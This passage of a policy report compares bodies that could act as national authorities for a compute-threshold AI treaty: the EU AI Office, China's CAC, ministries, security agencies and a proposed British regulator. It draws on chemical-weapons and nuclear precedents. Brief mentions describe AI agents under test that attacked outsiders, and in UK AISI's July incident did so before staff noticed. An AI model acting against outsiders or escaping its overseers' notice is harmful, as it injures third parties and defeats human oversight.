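One objection is that the Commission has other interests in the companies it supervises. The AI Act is meant to promote the uptake of AI and support innovation as well as protect people, and under the Omnibus the Office may run a "sandbox", a supervised scheme in which companies develop and test products with a regulator's help. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, home to most of the leading developers. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) suggests that the new powers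 could worsen an already tense relationship with American AI companies. If Washington threatened tariffs over a fine, the Commission would have to handle the tariff dispute while deciding on the fine.

Funding is another worry. The Omnibus requires the Union to give the Office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so its headcount still depends on the annual budget.

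The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. France could lobby for gentle treatment of Mistral, the French developer, but it could not order the Office to drop a case, as a national minister might order a department to do. The Office is therefore better protected than most national bodies from the government of a developer's home country, at least when that country is in the Union. It is much less protected from the priorities of the Commission, which it is part of. A separate agency would be less exposed to those priorities, but it might also have less influence over a very large company than the Commission does.

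### Who would designate the authority

A treaty obliges its parties to name national authorities, but the EU is not a state. This causes no difficulty under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because each member state is a party with its own authority and the EU is not a party. The same arrangement would be harder to use for an AI treaty, because the member states have given the EU the job of enforcing rules on general-purpose models.

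The regulator that looks like the natural choice for Germany's treaty authority would lack the power to get the information it needs. The Act makes market surveillance authorities in each member state responsible for most AI systems. These authorities check that products on sale comply with the law. The German government's draft implementing law gave the main role to the Bundesnetzagentur, an established regulator of telecoms and energy networks with experience of technical infrastructure. If Germany designated it as the treaty authority, it would have to answer to the treaty organisation about training runs in Germany, but the Act gives it no power to demand those answers from a model's provider.

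A national authority could ask the AI Office to act, but the existing routes, set out in the European Commission's *Article 75*, are slow and narrow. If an authority investigating a high-risk AI system cannot get information about the model inside it, the Office must supply what is relevant within 30 days. If the authority suspects a breach by a system under the Office's control, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. National authorities may also ask the Commission to use its powers over models, but only to help with their own tasks under the AI Act, which do not include treaty declarations.

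The simplest solution would be for the Union to join the treaty and designate the AI Office. EU law supports this, because the Union alone may conclude an agreement that would affect its common rules, and the AI Act contains common rules on these models. The Commission has already signed one AI treaty for the Union, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, in September 2024. Member states would probably resist leaving the treaty entirely to the Union, since national security remains their responsibility and a treaty with inspections would affect it.

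Nuclear safeguards provide a precedent for a compromise. Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, and its member states without nuclear weapons are all parties to a 1973 safeguards agreement. The European Commission collects reports from nuclear operators, and its inspectors work with those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The same arrangement for AI would let the Office collect declarations while each state remained answerable for its own territory. But Euratom's inspectors have a right to enter nuclear plants, and the AI Office has no equivalent right of access to training runs.

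### What the Act leaves out

The Act may also cover less than a treaty would. Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of who operates them. A company that trained a model solely for a defence ministry would have a strong argument that the Office had no authority over it. A treaty might exclude military work too, but if it did not, the Union would need another body to oversee military training runs, and member states would be unlikely to choose the Commission.

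The research exclusion matters more for ordinary commercial developers. Article 2 excludes models made solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. A compute treaty covers the training run, which takes place before any sale. A company could train an enormous model, use it only internally, and argue that the Act never applied.

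Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, according to Bot Mutiny. The answer may depend on whether the Act applies to models still being tested, as the companies' agents were when they attacked outsiders. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, Arab48 reports. The two-week notification rule partly supports her view, because it can require a provider to report a model before training has finished. It supports her less on models that a company never intends to sell.

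### The test case in Frankfurt

Suppose the data centre is in Frankfurt, the Union has joined the treaty, and the AI Office receives a question from the treaty organisation on a Monday. If the company plans to sell the model in Europe, the Office may already hold its notification. The Office can send an Article 91 request the same day, with a deadline on Thursday. Under the July regulation, it must take into account the company's right to be heard when it sets the deadline, and the company may ask for an extension. A company that has only been slow will probably answer, since it could be fined 3 per cent of its turnover if it doesn't.

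A company would have better arguments against an Article 91 request made for the treaty organisation than against a request under a law written for the treaty. An Article 91 request must serve to assess compliance with the AI Act, and the treaty organisation wants to know about compliance with the treaty. The company could also object that its model is still in development and not yet on the market. The Union could remove both objections with a short amendment, but as the law stands the company might reasonably wait for a court to settle them.

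If the developer does answer, the Office receives the compute figure and the training time. It needs the data centre's logs to test the utilisation figure behind them. The Office can demand any copies of the logs that the developer holds, but the data centre's owner is not a provider and has no duty to reply. The Office's confidentiality rules under Article 78 would also affect what it could send to the treaty organisation.

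If international inspectors came to Germany to check a training run, the Commission might appoint them as independent experts under Article 92, provided that they passed its selection procedure. But they would then be evaluating the model on the Commission's behalf, from wherever the provider gave them access. To enter the building, they would need the owner's consent or the help of a German authority with a power of entry. The Bundesnetzagentur can carry out inspections concerning AI systems on the AI Office's behalf, but the Act has no equivalent provision for training runs.

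## The case for a filing administration: the Cyberspace Administration of China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has probably had more practice than any other candidate at collecting forms from companies, which is much of a national authority's work. Companies have been filing formal descriptions of their algorithms with it since 2022, whereas the EU AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers only in August 2026. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) counts 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations in the CAC's algorithm register by November 2025. Each of those organisations has used the CAC's online portal, named an employee responsible for the algorithm and accepted a duty to report changes within ten working days. Companies could file treaty declarations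 through the same portal.

The CAC could also add that form quickly. It makes binding rules without a vote in the legislature, usually together with other ministries. In 2023 it turned a draft on generative AI into a final text in three months. In 2025 it added the labelling of AI-generated content to the same filing system. Rules on chatbots that imitate people followed in July 2026.

### Three sets of rules

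The first rules, in force since March 2022, cover recommendation algorithms, which choose what a user sees in a news feed, search results or an online shop. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), a provider must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The rules define neither phrase, but in practice regulators treat AI services that the public can use as covered. Within ten working days of launching the service, the provider must submit its name, the type of algorithm, the field of application, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. If the papers are complete, the CAC or its provincial office has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the provider must display.

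Companies file much more than the public can see. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) found from the portal's user manual that companies are asked for the name and source of every dataset used to train the algorithm. The public entries were usually a single page long. The entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform, described an algorithm that adds up a topic's popularity in searches, discussions and shares and multiplies the total by a rate of interaction. Sheehan and Du remark that an outsider could have guessed this. They also found no sign that filing gave the state access to a company's code.

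A company that does not file receives a warning and an order to file. If it refuses, or the case is serious, the authorities can suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, at most about US$14,300. A company that files false information can lose its filing and pay the same fine.

The second set of rules took effect in January 2023 and covers "deep synthesis", the generation of text, voices, music, images and virtual people. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview of Chinese AI rules by the law firm Han Kun, both the company that offers such a service and the company that supplies its technology must file. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, explains that the requirements otherwise largely repeat those of 2022. Because both roles require a filing, Baidu filed its Ernie model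 twice, as a service provider for its app and website and as a technology supplier for its business products. The supplier's duty to file would be useful under a treaty because it covers companies that develop a model for others to sell.

The third set, on generative AI services, took effect in August 2023. Article 17, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires services with the same public opinion or mobilisation properties to undergo a security assessment and file under the 2022 procedure. This changed very little on paper, but in practice the CAC set up a second, much stricter filing for large models alongside the old one. Companies submit a security self-assessment, the user agreement, their rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The CAC does not publish these documents,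 but it does publish a list of the services that pass. A product that only calls a model already on the list needs a lighter registration with the local authorities.

The Measures leave most penalties to other laws. Where those laws have no applicable rule, officials can issue a warning, order a correction and, as a last step, suspend the service. A company may lose business sooner, because some app stores have removed products without a filing number and now ask for one before they list an app.

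### How many services have filed

By the end of October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing and another 955 applications had registered locally, according to CAC figures reported in ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The national list gained 497 services in those ten months, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Many of the same products also appear in the older algorithm register, so adding its 5,822 entries to these totals would count those products twice.

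The figures count services. One company may have several services, and several services may use the same model. Pi and colleagues found 33 entries for Tencent in the algorithm register but only two for DeepSeek, whose January 2025 model attracted worldwide attention. A treaty organisation looking for the largest training runs would learn very little from each company's number of entries.

### One service's route to a filing number

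Apple had to complete a filing before it could offer Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its phones, in China. Its Shanghai subsidiary did so on 8 July 2026, according to the technology news site IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026). The steps Apple took are not public, but Bit Wise reconstructed the usual procedure from interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. The lawyers disagreed on some details and warned that the procedure kept changing.

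A company normally starts with the ordinary algorithm filing, which is largely a formality. If its service is open to the public, it then makes the large-model filing. The company tests its own model and submits the results with the other attachments to the provincial office of the CAC, which for Apple would be Shanghai's. It also creates test accounts so that officials can question the model before launch. Some of the lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced this testing to other organisations. If the testers dislike the model's answers, the company adjusts the model and submits it again, sometimes several times. Once the officials are satisfied, the service receives its number and appears on the public list.

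Apple's filing number is Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057. The digits appear to begin with a date, 16 June 2025. If that is when Apple applied, the filing took almost thirteen months. On 29 September 2026 the Chinese certificates for the iPhone 15 Pro and later iPhones were updated with this number and those of two models from Alibaba, which supplies some of the features, so the certificates now identify the AI models on each phone.

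Scholars disagree about whether this procedure is a registration or a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang has described companies as merely registering their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argues that officials turned registration into something closer to a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The testing described by the lawyers supports Sheehan's reading, at least for large public services. *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024) also supports it, recording that Baidu's chatbot became fully accessible to the public in September 2023, after the government approved its filing.

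The licence reading is more encouraging for a treaty, because a company that wants to launch its next product has a strong reason to answer the CAC's questions about the last one. But this pressure works only on companies with something to launch.

### Whether the CAC would see an internal training run

The filing rules exist mainly to control the content AI services provide to the public. Generative AI services must uphold "Core Socialist Values", and the keyword list and test questions help officials check that they do. All the insiders Bit Wise interviewed expected content to be central to the official tests.

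Article 2 of the 2023 Measures exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore train a very large model, use it internally to design chips or write software, and never file. Officials might learn of the training run in some other way, but these rules would not require anyone to report it.

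The exemption may cover many models. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 large models and that about 45 per cent had been filed successfully, leaving roughly 170 without a completed filing. Some filings were presumably still under review, and 60 of the 305 models came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public service. The estimate is old, but the exemption has not changed.

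A provider may be able to complete the filing without disclosing anything about its model's training compute, which the EU's AI Act requires providers to document. Neither the list in the 2022 rules nor the attachments that the lawyers described include the number of chips, the length of the training run or the total operations. The CAC asks in more detail about training data, and a 2025 national standard adds audits of that data, but the CAC would need to ask about compute to administer a treaty with a compute threshold.

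The filing deadline would also have to change. The 2022 rules set it after a service's launch, and the large-model filing moved the check to before launch. A compute treaty would need to require filing no later than the start of training. The CAC could write such a rule, but it would be regulating research for the first time under a system that expressly exempts it.

It is less clear that the CAC could check the answers. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which employees of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. That was in the register's early days, and the officials have handled many more filings since. But one of the lawyers interviewed in 2024 said that the agency was struggling with the number of filings, and Pi and colleagues are still unsure whether it can verify detailed submissions.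 The agency's experience in testing chatbots' political answers would not help it much in checking a disputed utilisation figure.

### Powers to question, inspect and punish

Article 19 of the 2023 Measures requires providers to cooperate when the authorities inspect a generative AI service. They must explain the sources, scale and types of their training data, how they labelled it and how their algorithms work, and give any technical help needed. The 2022 rules also require recommendation services to preserve network records. The CAC can therefore compel data, but only from service providers, which excludes a firm that only rents out a data centre for someone else's training run.

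The CAC and its local offices use their powers often. Unfiled models were among the first targets of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, according to Mondaq's review of that year's Chinese AI regulation, *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. In Shanghai, platforms directed by the local office had taken down more than 2,700 AI agents by June 2025. The first phase of a 2026 campaign dealt with over 14,000 non-compliant AI products nationwide, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). No other candidate has acted against so many products. But local penalties are mainly for harmful content and missing filings, which officials can find by opening an app. To detect a false compute figure, they would have to examine the machines.

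Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, the main statute behind these rules, raised its fines from 1 January 2026. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the maximum for an ordinary network operator that neglects its security duties rose from 100,000 yuan to 2 million (about US$286,000) where the consequences are grave, such as a large data leak. For operators of critical infrastructure, it rose to 10 million yuan where the consequences are especially grave. Even the higher maximum is tiny beside the EU's 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and a company that understated its compute would not necessarily have caused the harm that triggers it. The CAC's strongest sanction is still its power to keep a product off the market.

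The amendment also added an article on AI, which commits the state to support research, algorithms, training data and computing infrastructure. According to the IP Helpdesk (2025), an EU advisory service for companies, the article also mentions better ethical standards and safety supervision. These are statements of policy, but a treaty authority would need a specific legal requirement for training runs to be reported. Another change extends the law to any foreign conduct that endangers China's cybersecurity. That would not obviously cover a Chinese company that trained a model in a rented data centre abroad, since the training run need not endanger any network.

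### A state body and a Party body

The CAC, which issues rules and receives filings under its state name, is also an office of the Chinese Communist Party. Under its Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, it serves the Party commission that sets internet policy. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*, a record of the law's passage, lists the Party office as one of the two principal drafters of the amendment. The same organisation therefore helps write the law, makes rules under it and enforces them. Article 3 of the law, in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*, places all cybersecurity work under the Party's leadership.

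The CAC does not need companies' goodwill in the way that UK AISI does. It decides whether their products can go on sale, so a developer cannot punish it by withdrawing access. Local interests complicate this a little, because Shenzhen's government offers companies up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm they register and may not want its officials to be strict about filings. The head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, also promised in August 2024 to make large-model filing easier and cheaper. Still, the CAC is well placed to stand up to a developer that China's leadership does not want to protect.

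If the Party leadership decided that a training run was too important to declare, the CAC would have no separate authority to object, and a company that wanted to comply would be unwise to appeal to foreigners. Other governments could reasonably worry about this, although India's chemical weapons authority is under government control too. Independence in China could mean, more narrowly, that the officials who check declarations work separately from those who promote the AI industry and keep the original logs for international inspectors to examine. The other treaty members would then depend on the inspectors, not the CAC, to discover a run that Beijing wanted to hide.

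### Other Chinese candidates

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also runs China's day-to-day work under the Chemical Weapons Convention, has an advantage over the CAC in that its draft rules on the ethical review of AI cover research and development. It published the rules with other departments in August 2025. The review would examine bias, robustness and the management of logs, among other things. Outside experts would have to review a project a second time if it involved activities on a special list, which in the draft includes work on human-machine fusion, systems that steer public opinion and highly autonomous decision-making. The list is not based on compute, but the ministries can change it as needed and could presumably add training runs above a compute threshold. The ministry's weakness is that it is also responsible for the industry's growth.

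The Ministry of Science and Technology has a smaller part in AI regulation. It co-signed the 2023 Measures, and on 16 October 2026 it joined the Ministry of Commerce in proposing export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to large models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry also runs a registration for technology exports. This is closer to a treaty declaration in one respect, because it covers the model itself rather than a service built on it. The developers DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the registration in October for the open-source release and foreign licensing of their models, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. MiniMax's registration included models it had not yet released, according to a Reuters report in Lianhe Zaobao, *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.

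However, export registration applies only when technology leaves China. The proposed controls would treat installing a restricted model on computers abroad as an export, but not letting foreign customers use it over the internet. A model that stayed on its developer's own machines would not be subject to either the commerce ministry's registration or the CAC's filing.

The China AI Safety and Development Association is the nearest Chinese equivalent to UK AISI. This network of research institutions, launched in 2025, represents China in discussions with foreign AI safety institutes. Its members could supply the technical knowledge that the CAC may lack, much as a research institute did for Portugal's chemical weapons authority. But neither the 2022 rules nor the 2023 Measures give it a role in filing or inspection, so it could hardly serve as the national authority itself.

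China may settle these questions in a general AI law. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, said in July 2026 that work on one would speed up. Such a law could give the CAC power over training runs, or it could give that power to the industry ministry and leave the CAC to regulate AI services offered to the public.

### A training run in Guizhou

Suppose a Chinese developer has trained its model in a rented data centre in Guizhou, and the treaty organisation's question reaches the CAC on a Monday. If the developer already runs a public chatbot, the CAC has the name and identity papers of the employee responsible for its algorithm, and an official can call that person the same morning. The developer will probably send its compute figures by Wednesday, even if its lawyers doubt that it has to, because it will want approval for later products.

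It would be reasonable to doubt that the CAC could oversee unreleased models. The CAC can inspect generative AI services, but a model that nobody outside the company has used is not yet a service under the Measures. If the developer sells nothing to the public, the CAC may have no file on it and no approval to withhold. The usual filing deadlines of ten and 30 working days would also be too long for the treaty, so China would need a new rule with a shorter deadline.

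When the figures arrive, someone must compare them with the data centre's logs. The CAC could ask the owner for the logs under the Cybersecurity Law, which covers network operation in general, or turn to the police, whose ministry co-signed the 2023 Measures. An owner in Guizhou would be unlikely to refuse either. The CAC would then need engineers from a research institute or a testing firm to judge whether the chips had run at 30 or 40 per cent of full speed.

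Admitting the international inspectors would be the hardest part. The Measures provide only for inspections by Chinese departments, and they forbid officials to pass on commercial or state secrets unlawfully. The CAC might get its own staff into the building within a day, but the Party leadership would almost certainly decide whether to give a foreign team access to a leading developer's computers, and it might not decide by Friday.

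## The case for a ministry, and how independent the authority must be

China's leaders, and those of some other countries, would want to decide whether foreign inspectors may enter a data centre. A government might therefore prefer to make a ministry the national authority, since a minister can raise the question with the head of government the same day and speak for the state once they have agreed on an answer.

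Every ministry has other work that can conflict with enforcing a treaty. A trade minister wants exports, a digital minister wants new data centres, and either might prefer not to learn that a leading company has broken the treaty. Before choosing a ministry, a government has to ask how much the ministry's other aims would interfere with checking companies' figures, and whether the law could protect the officials who check them.

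### Where chemical weapons authorities sit

Foreign ministries have the largest share of the work under the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to the OPCW's model decree, most states had formed an interministerial body by 2008. The foreign ministry usually chaired it, and sometimes the defence or industry ministry did. In a few states, the president's office or the health or environment ministry chaired it.

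Six states show how varied the choice has been. The OPCW described France's arrangement in 2008, and Tanzman and Kellman described South Africa's in *Use of the Web Edition of the Manual for National Implementation* (2000). Both arrangements may have changed since then. The sources for the other four states are more recent: Australia (Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, ASNO), the United Kingdom (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*), India (Department of Chemicals & Petrochemicals) and Singapore (Singapore Customs, *Legislation*).

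| State | National authority | Others with a part in the work |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | A safeguards office at the foreign ministry | The minister, who publishes expectations for the office |
| Britain | The energy department | An export control unit in the trade department |
| France (2008) | The foreign minister | Ministers for industry, defence, the interior and customs |
| India | An office of the Cabinet Secretariat | The chemicals department, which administers the Act |
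| Singapore | The customs service | The foreign ministry, which leads on the Act |
| South Africa (2000) | A council on weapons of mass destruction | Foreign affairs and defence officials and industry representatives, as council members |

The department hosting Britain's chemical weapons authority has changed four times since 2006, when the authority used the trade and industry department's website. It later belonged to the Department for Business, Enterprise and Regulatory Reform, and by 2009 to the energy and climate department. The *Chemical Weapons 2016 Annual Report* (BEIS, 2017) places it in BEIS, a merged business and energy department. It is now in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which gives yearly figures for the whole period.

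| Host | Year | Organisations declaring ordinary organic chemicals | Organisations reporting smaller amounts of listed chemicals | OPCW inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTI | 2006 | 134 | 285 | 11 |
| BERR | 2008 | 111 | 200 | 7 |
| DECC | 2009 | 111 | 199 | 7 |
| BEIS | 2017 | 85 | 284 | 9 |
| Energy Security and Net Zero | 2025 | 66 | 253 | 5 |

The moves between departments seem to have done little harm. In 2025 the authority met every international deadline. A 1996 Act gives its powers to "the Secretary of State", a title most senior British ministers share, so the authority could change departments without a new law. The number of organic chemical producers also fell in years without a move, which suggests the industry is shrinking. The OPCW chooses which sites to inspect.

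The number of organisations reporting smaller amounts fell from 285 in 2006 to 193 in 2010, then recovered to 289 by 2012. Some may have lost touch with the authority while it changed departments twice, but the financial crisis happened in the same years and could also explain the fall. The authority's later moves between departments, in 2016 and 2023, made almost no difference to the number.

A new host still needs money. Russia created a Munitions Agency in June 1999 to store and dispose of its chemical weapons, according to FAS's *Russian Munitions Agency*, and within months the agency's head warned that Russia might fail to meet its commitments. The Military News Agency reported in *Russia Fails to Complete 2000 Chemical Weapons Destruction Plan* (2000) that Russia missed its destruction plan for that year because it lacked funds. Collecting declarations costs much less than destroying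 weapons, but the host may have other expenses. In Britain, for example, DECC paid the country's annual subscription to the OPCW while it hosted the authority.

### What each ministry would bring

A trade or industry ministry usually has the best contacts with companies and may already license their exports. In the test case, its officials could call the developer and the data centre's owner on the first morning. But companies also turn to this ministry when a regulation costs them business, and its minister will want the industry to do well, so its officials have a reason to sympathise if the developer's lawyers ask for another week.

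A foreign ministry has less to do with the industry's growth. It knows how treaties work, can arrange inspectors' visas and can commit the state to an answer. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has housed that country's chemical weapons authority since August 1997, two months before Pakistan ratified the Convention. But few diplomats could check a utilisation figure, and a foreign ministry seldom has any power over companies, so it must ask other departments to act, which takes time. In Belarus, according to Tanzman and Kellman, the foreign ministry had to make all its decisions jointly with other agencies, including the finance ministry, the customs committee and the commander of the border troops. Joint decisions may be tolerable for an annual chemical declaration, which is due up to 90 days after the year ends, but they would be very hard to reach in five days.

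A digital ministry is more likely to employ people who understand training runs, or to oversee an institute that does, as Britain's oversees UK AISI. But its conflict of interest may be worse than a trade ministry's. A digital minister may depend on a few AI companies for most of the investment the ministry hopes to announce, while a trade minister who offends an AI company still has other industries to support, such as carmaking and farming. India faced a similar choice with chemicals. Its chemicals department administers the Act, but the national authority is in the Cabinet Secretariat, which serves the whole cabinet. The department still has a say through one of its officials, who is on the authority's list of directors alongside officials from the home affairs, environment and agriculture ministries.

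India's arrangement also shows why the head of government's office might be a good host. The chairperson of India's authority, NACWC, has the rank of a ministry's top civil servant and reports to the Cabinet Secretary, according to its staff list. Under the Union of India's Act, the authority can issue binding directions to "any person, officer or authority", including other departments. In the test case, an authority with that power could order a reluctant energy regulator to hand over a data centre's electricity records on the second day.

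The objection to this host is its closeness to the country's leader. If a prime minister has made an election promise that depends on one AI company, the prime minister's officials will find it hard to report that the company has exceeded a treaty limit. The White House's direction of CAISSI raises the same worry about an evaluation institute. An office at the centre of government also has many emergencies to handle, and may neglect routine declarations until one causes trouble.

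### Three kinds of independence

People who call for an independent authority may mean any of three things. Independence from ministers means ministers cannot tell the authority what to find, or dismiss its head for an unwelcome finding. Independence from the companies it inspects means the companies do not control its decisions, money or staff, and it does not need their goodwill to do its job. Independence from the agency that promotes the industry means the officials who check companies do not work for a body whose purpose is to help those companies grow.

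An authority can have one of these without the others. The EU AI Office is part of the Commission and the CAC is an office of the Party, so both can resist a company more easily than they can resist their political leaders.

Australia has gone a long way towards making its safeguards office, ASNO, independent of ministers while keeping it inside government. According to ASNO's history, the office joined the Primary Industries and Energy portfolio in 1987, and a statute that year made its director an independent statutory officer. The office is now at the foreign ministry. In ASNO's *Statement of Expectations* (2025), the responsible minister recognised the head's independence, set out expectations for the office's regulatory work and asked for a reply, with both documents to be published on the office's website. The head of the office, Geoffrey Shaw, replied in his *Statement of Intent* (2025).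 The minister can still influence the office in private, but a published exchange makes it easier to notice when an instruction goes beyond general policy.

The Convention is a worse example of independence from companies. The OPCW's model decree suggests a governing board with seats for the chamber of commerce and the chemical industry's association, and notes that many states have such boards. The board supervises the officials who collect declarations and can give them orders. The decree lets a state choose whether the board decides by majority or consensus, and under consensus an industry member could block a decision. In South Africa, the chemical, biological, space and nuclear industries had representatives on the council that served as the authority.

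An industry seat on the authority's board may do little harm in chemicals, where Britain's authority alone deals with about 350 organisations a year and an industry association has to speak for all its members. There are far fewer frontier AI developers, so the industry's representative on an AI board might well work for the company under inspection. Companies could instead advise the authority on its forms and procedures through a separate committee, without a vote on individual cases. Tanzman and Kellman noticed a trend towards advisory boards of this kind as early as 2000.

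### Separating promotion from regulation

The United States has a precedent for the third kind of independence, which is independence from the agency that promotes the industry. A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage private companies to build nuclear power plants and to regulate the plants' safety. By the early 1970s, critics argued that its enthusiasm for nuclear power had made it too lenient. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, giving licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and development to another agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

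After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that some of the old agency's promotional thinking still influenced the NRC. The reform also gave the NRC only limited protection from politicians. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson.

The same principle later entered international law. States drafted the Convention on Nuclear Safety after the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl accidents, according to the IAEA, and it took effect in October 1996. Under Article 8(2), each state must take appropriate steps to keep the regulator's functions effectively separate from those of any organisation "concerned with the promotion or utilization of nuclear energy" (Centre for International Law, *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety*, 1994).

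The wording separates functions, so two bodies under the same minister might satisfy it if neither could interfere with the other. Article 8(1) adds that the regulator must have adequate authority, competence, money and staff. An AI treaty could borrow both paragraphs. A digital ministry that gives grants to AI companies would then have to let another body check their declarations.

These precedents fit a treaty's national authority only in part, because the nuclear regulator does not have to represent its government. Article 5 of the nuclear convention requires the state itself to report on what it has done, and other states discuss the report at meetings no more than three years apart. A chemical weapons authority reports for the state and may also have to argue for it. Under the OPCW's model decree, it exists partly to "carry out the policy of the government", and its board helps to draft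 the state's positions in The Hague. India's Act requires its authority to counter any "frivolous or defamatory request" by another state for an inspection of India. A body with that duty cannot be wholly independent of the Indian government, and other states should not treat it as if it were.

Even if a minister controls the diplomacy, the checking can be independent of the minister. Suppose the company in the test case reports 30 per cent utilisation, but officials conclude from the data centre's logs that the true figure was 40 per cent, enough to put the run over the threshold. A minister can reasonably decide how to explain this to the treaty organisation, but should not be able to change the 40 to 30. A statute could leave that finding to an officer whom the minister cannot overrule, and require the ministry to forward it with any comments of its own. American nuclear practice offers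 a partial model. The NRC's rules require certain plants to report for international safeguards and admit IAEA inspectors, while diplomats represent the United States in Vienna.

Separating the authority from the agency that promotes AI requires no such compromise, because a government can represent itself to a treaty organisation without giving the job to the ministry that subsidises its AI companies.

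### The security agencies' case

Defence ministries and intelligence agencies are serious candidates for the role. An AI authority might hold material that foreign spies want, including model weights, and these agencies already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. They also have information that a civilian office may not be allowed to read. If an intelligence report suggested that a company had a second, undeclared data centre, a civilian official without clearance would not know about it and would keep checking only the first one's logs. UK AISI's July incident, in which AI agents acted against outsiders before its staff noticed, makes it harder to assume that a civilian body would keep a company's weights safe. In Washington, some have proposed giving model reviews to the National Security Agency.

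Foreign inspectors would have reason to distrust an intelligence agency as their host. They would be relying on declarations from an organisation whose job includes keeping secrets from foreign governments, and its officers would escort them around the data centre, perhaps while trying to find out what the inspectors knew. Companies might worry that the agency would use their information for its own purposes, since early access to a model that finds software flaws would help it break into foreign computers.

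Chemical inspections have already raised a milder form of this worry. Tanzman and Kellman note that states had to decide whether prosecutors could use the Convention's checks to start unrelated investigations, for example by comparing a company's declared production with its tax returns. A company can contest a tax case in court, but it might never learn that an intelligence agency had used its declaration for something else.

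The nuclear rule on separation also counts against these agencies, because it covers organisations that use nuclear energy as well as those that promote it. By analogy, a defence ministry that relies on a company's frontier model should not check that company's declarations, since it would have a strong interest in keeping the model available.

Experience under the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that a civilian authority can manage inspections of military sites. Britain's national authority was part of the energy department in 2025, when two of the country's five OPCW inspections were at Porton Down, a defence laboratory. The department reports that all five ended without unresolved issues. In France in 2008, the defence minister prepared declarations for military sites and arranged escorts for inspectors there, but the foreign minister sent the declarations to the OPCW.

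An AI authority could use security agencies in a similar way, to vet its staff, test its computer security and brief a few cleared officials on suspected violations, without the agencies taking over companies' files. The agencies would still have some reason to worry about theft, because model weights are far easier to copy than chemicals are to remove from Porton Down. The authority could reduce that risk by examining weights on the company's own premises and keeping no copy.

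### Which host suits which purpose

For most states the choice would matter very little, because they would have no large training runs to declare. The OPCW says that one or two people in an existing ministry can serve as the authority for a state with no chemical weapons and little or no chemical industry to declare. A foreign ministry could fill this role for AI at almost no cost.

A state with large data centres but no leading developers needs officials who can read logs and enter buildings. An energy ministry or customs service would be a reasonable host for the authority if it already inspects industrial sites, although the government might still worry about losing investment in data centres.

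Countries with frontier developers would face the most suspicion from other states. If they want to reassure their rivals, they should not put the national authority in an industry ministry, a digital ministry or an intelligence agency. A foreign ministry would be better, provided it had to forward the findings of a checking office with an independent statutory head, as in Australia.

If a government cares most about meeting a five-day deadline, the head of government's office has the advantage, because it can settle a dispute between departments in an afternoon. It would still need other officials to carry out the checks. A defence ministry makes most sense for a treaty between two rivals that covers only military training runs, since there would be few commercial customers to reassure and each side would expect to deal with the other's officers.

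## The case for a new or divided authority

No body examined so far passes all five tests, so a government might not designate any of them as they stand. It could instead ask its parliament to create a new authority with all the necessary powers, or divide the tasks among a ministry, a regulator and an institute.

### Proposals for a new British regulator

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, called on 13 July 2026 for a British regulator for AI developers. The regulator would be able to compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their public release and intervene when someone identifies a harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The group praised UK AISI's technical ability but argued that AISI's findings do not lead to regulatory action.

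These powers concern what a model can do and whether the public may use it. Release conditions would have little effect on a company that trained a very large model and kept it for internal use. To serve as a treaty authority, the regulator would also need a right to know how much compute the company had used.

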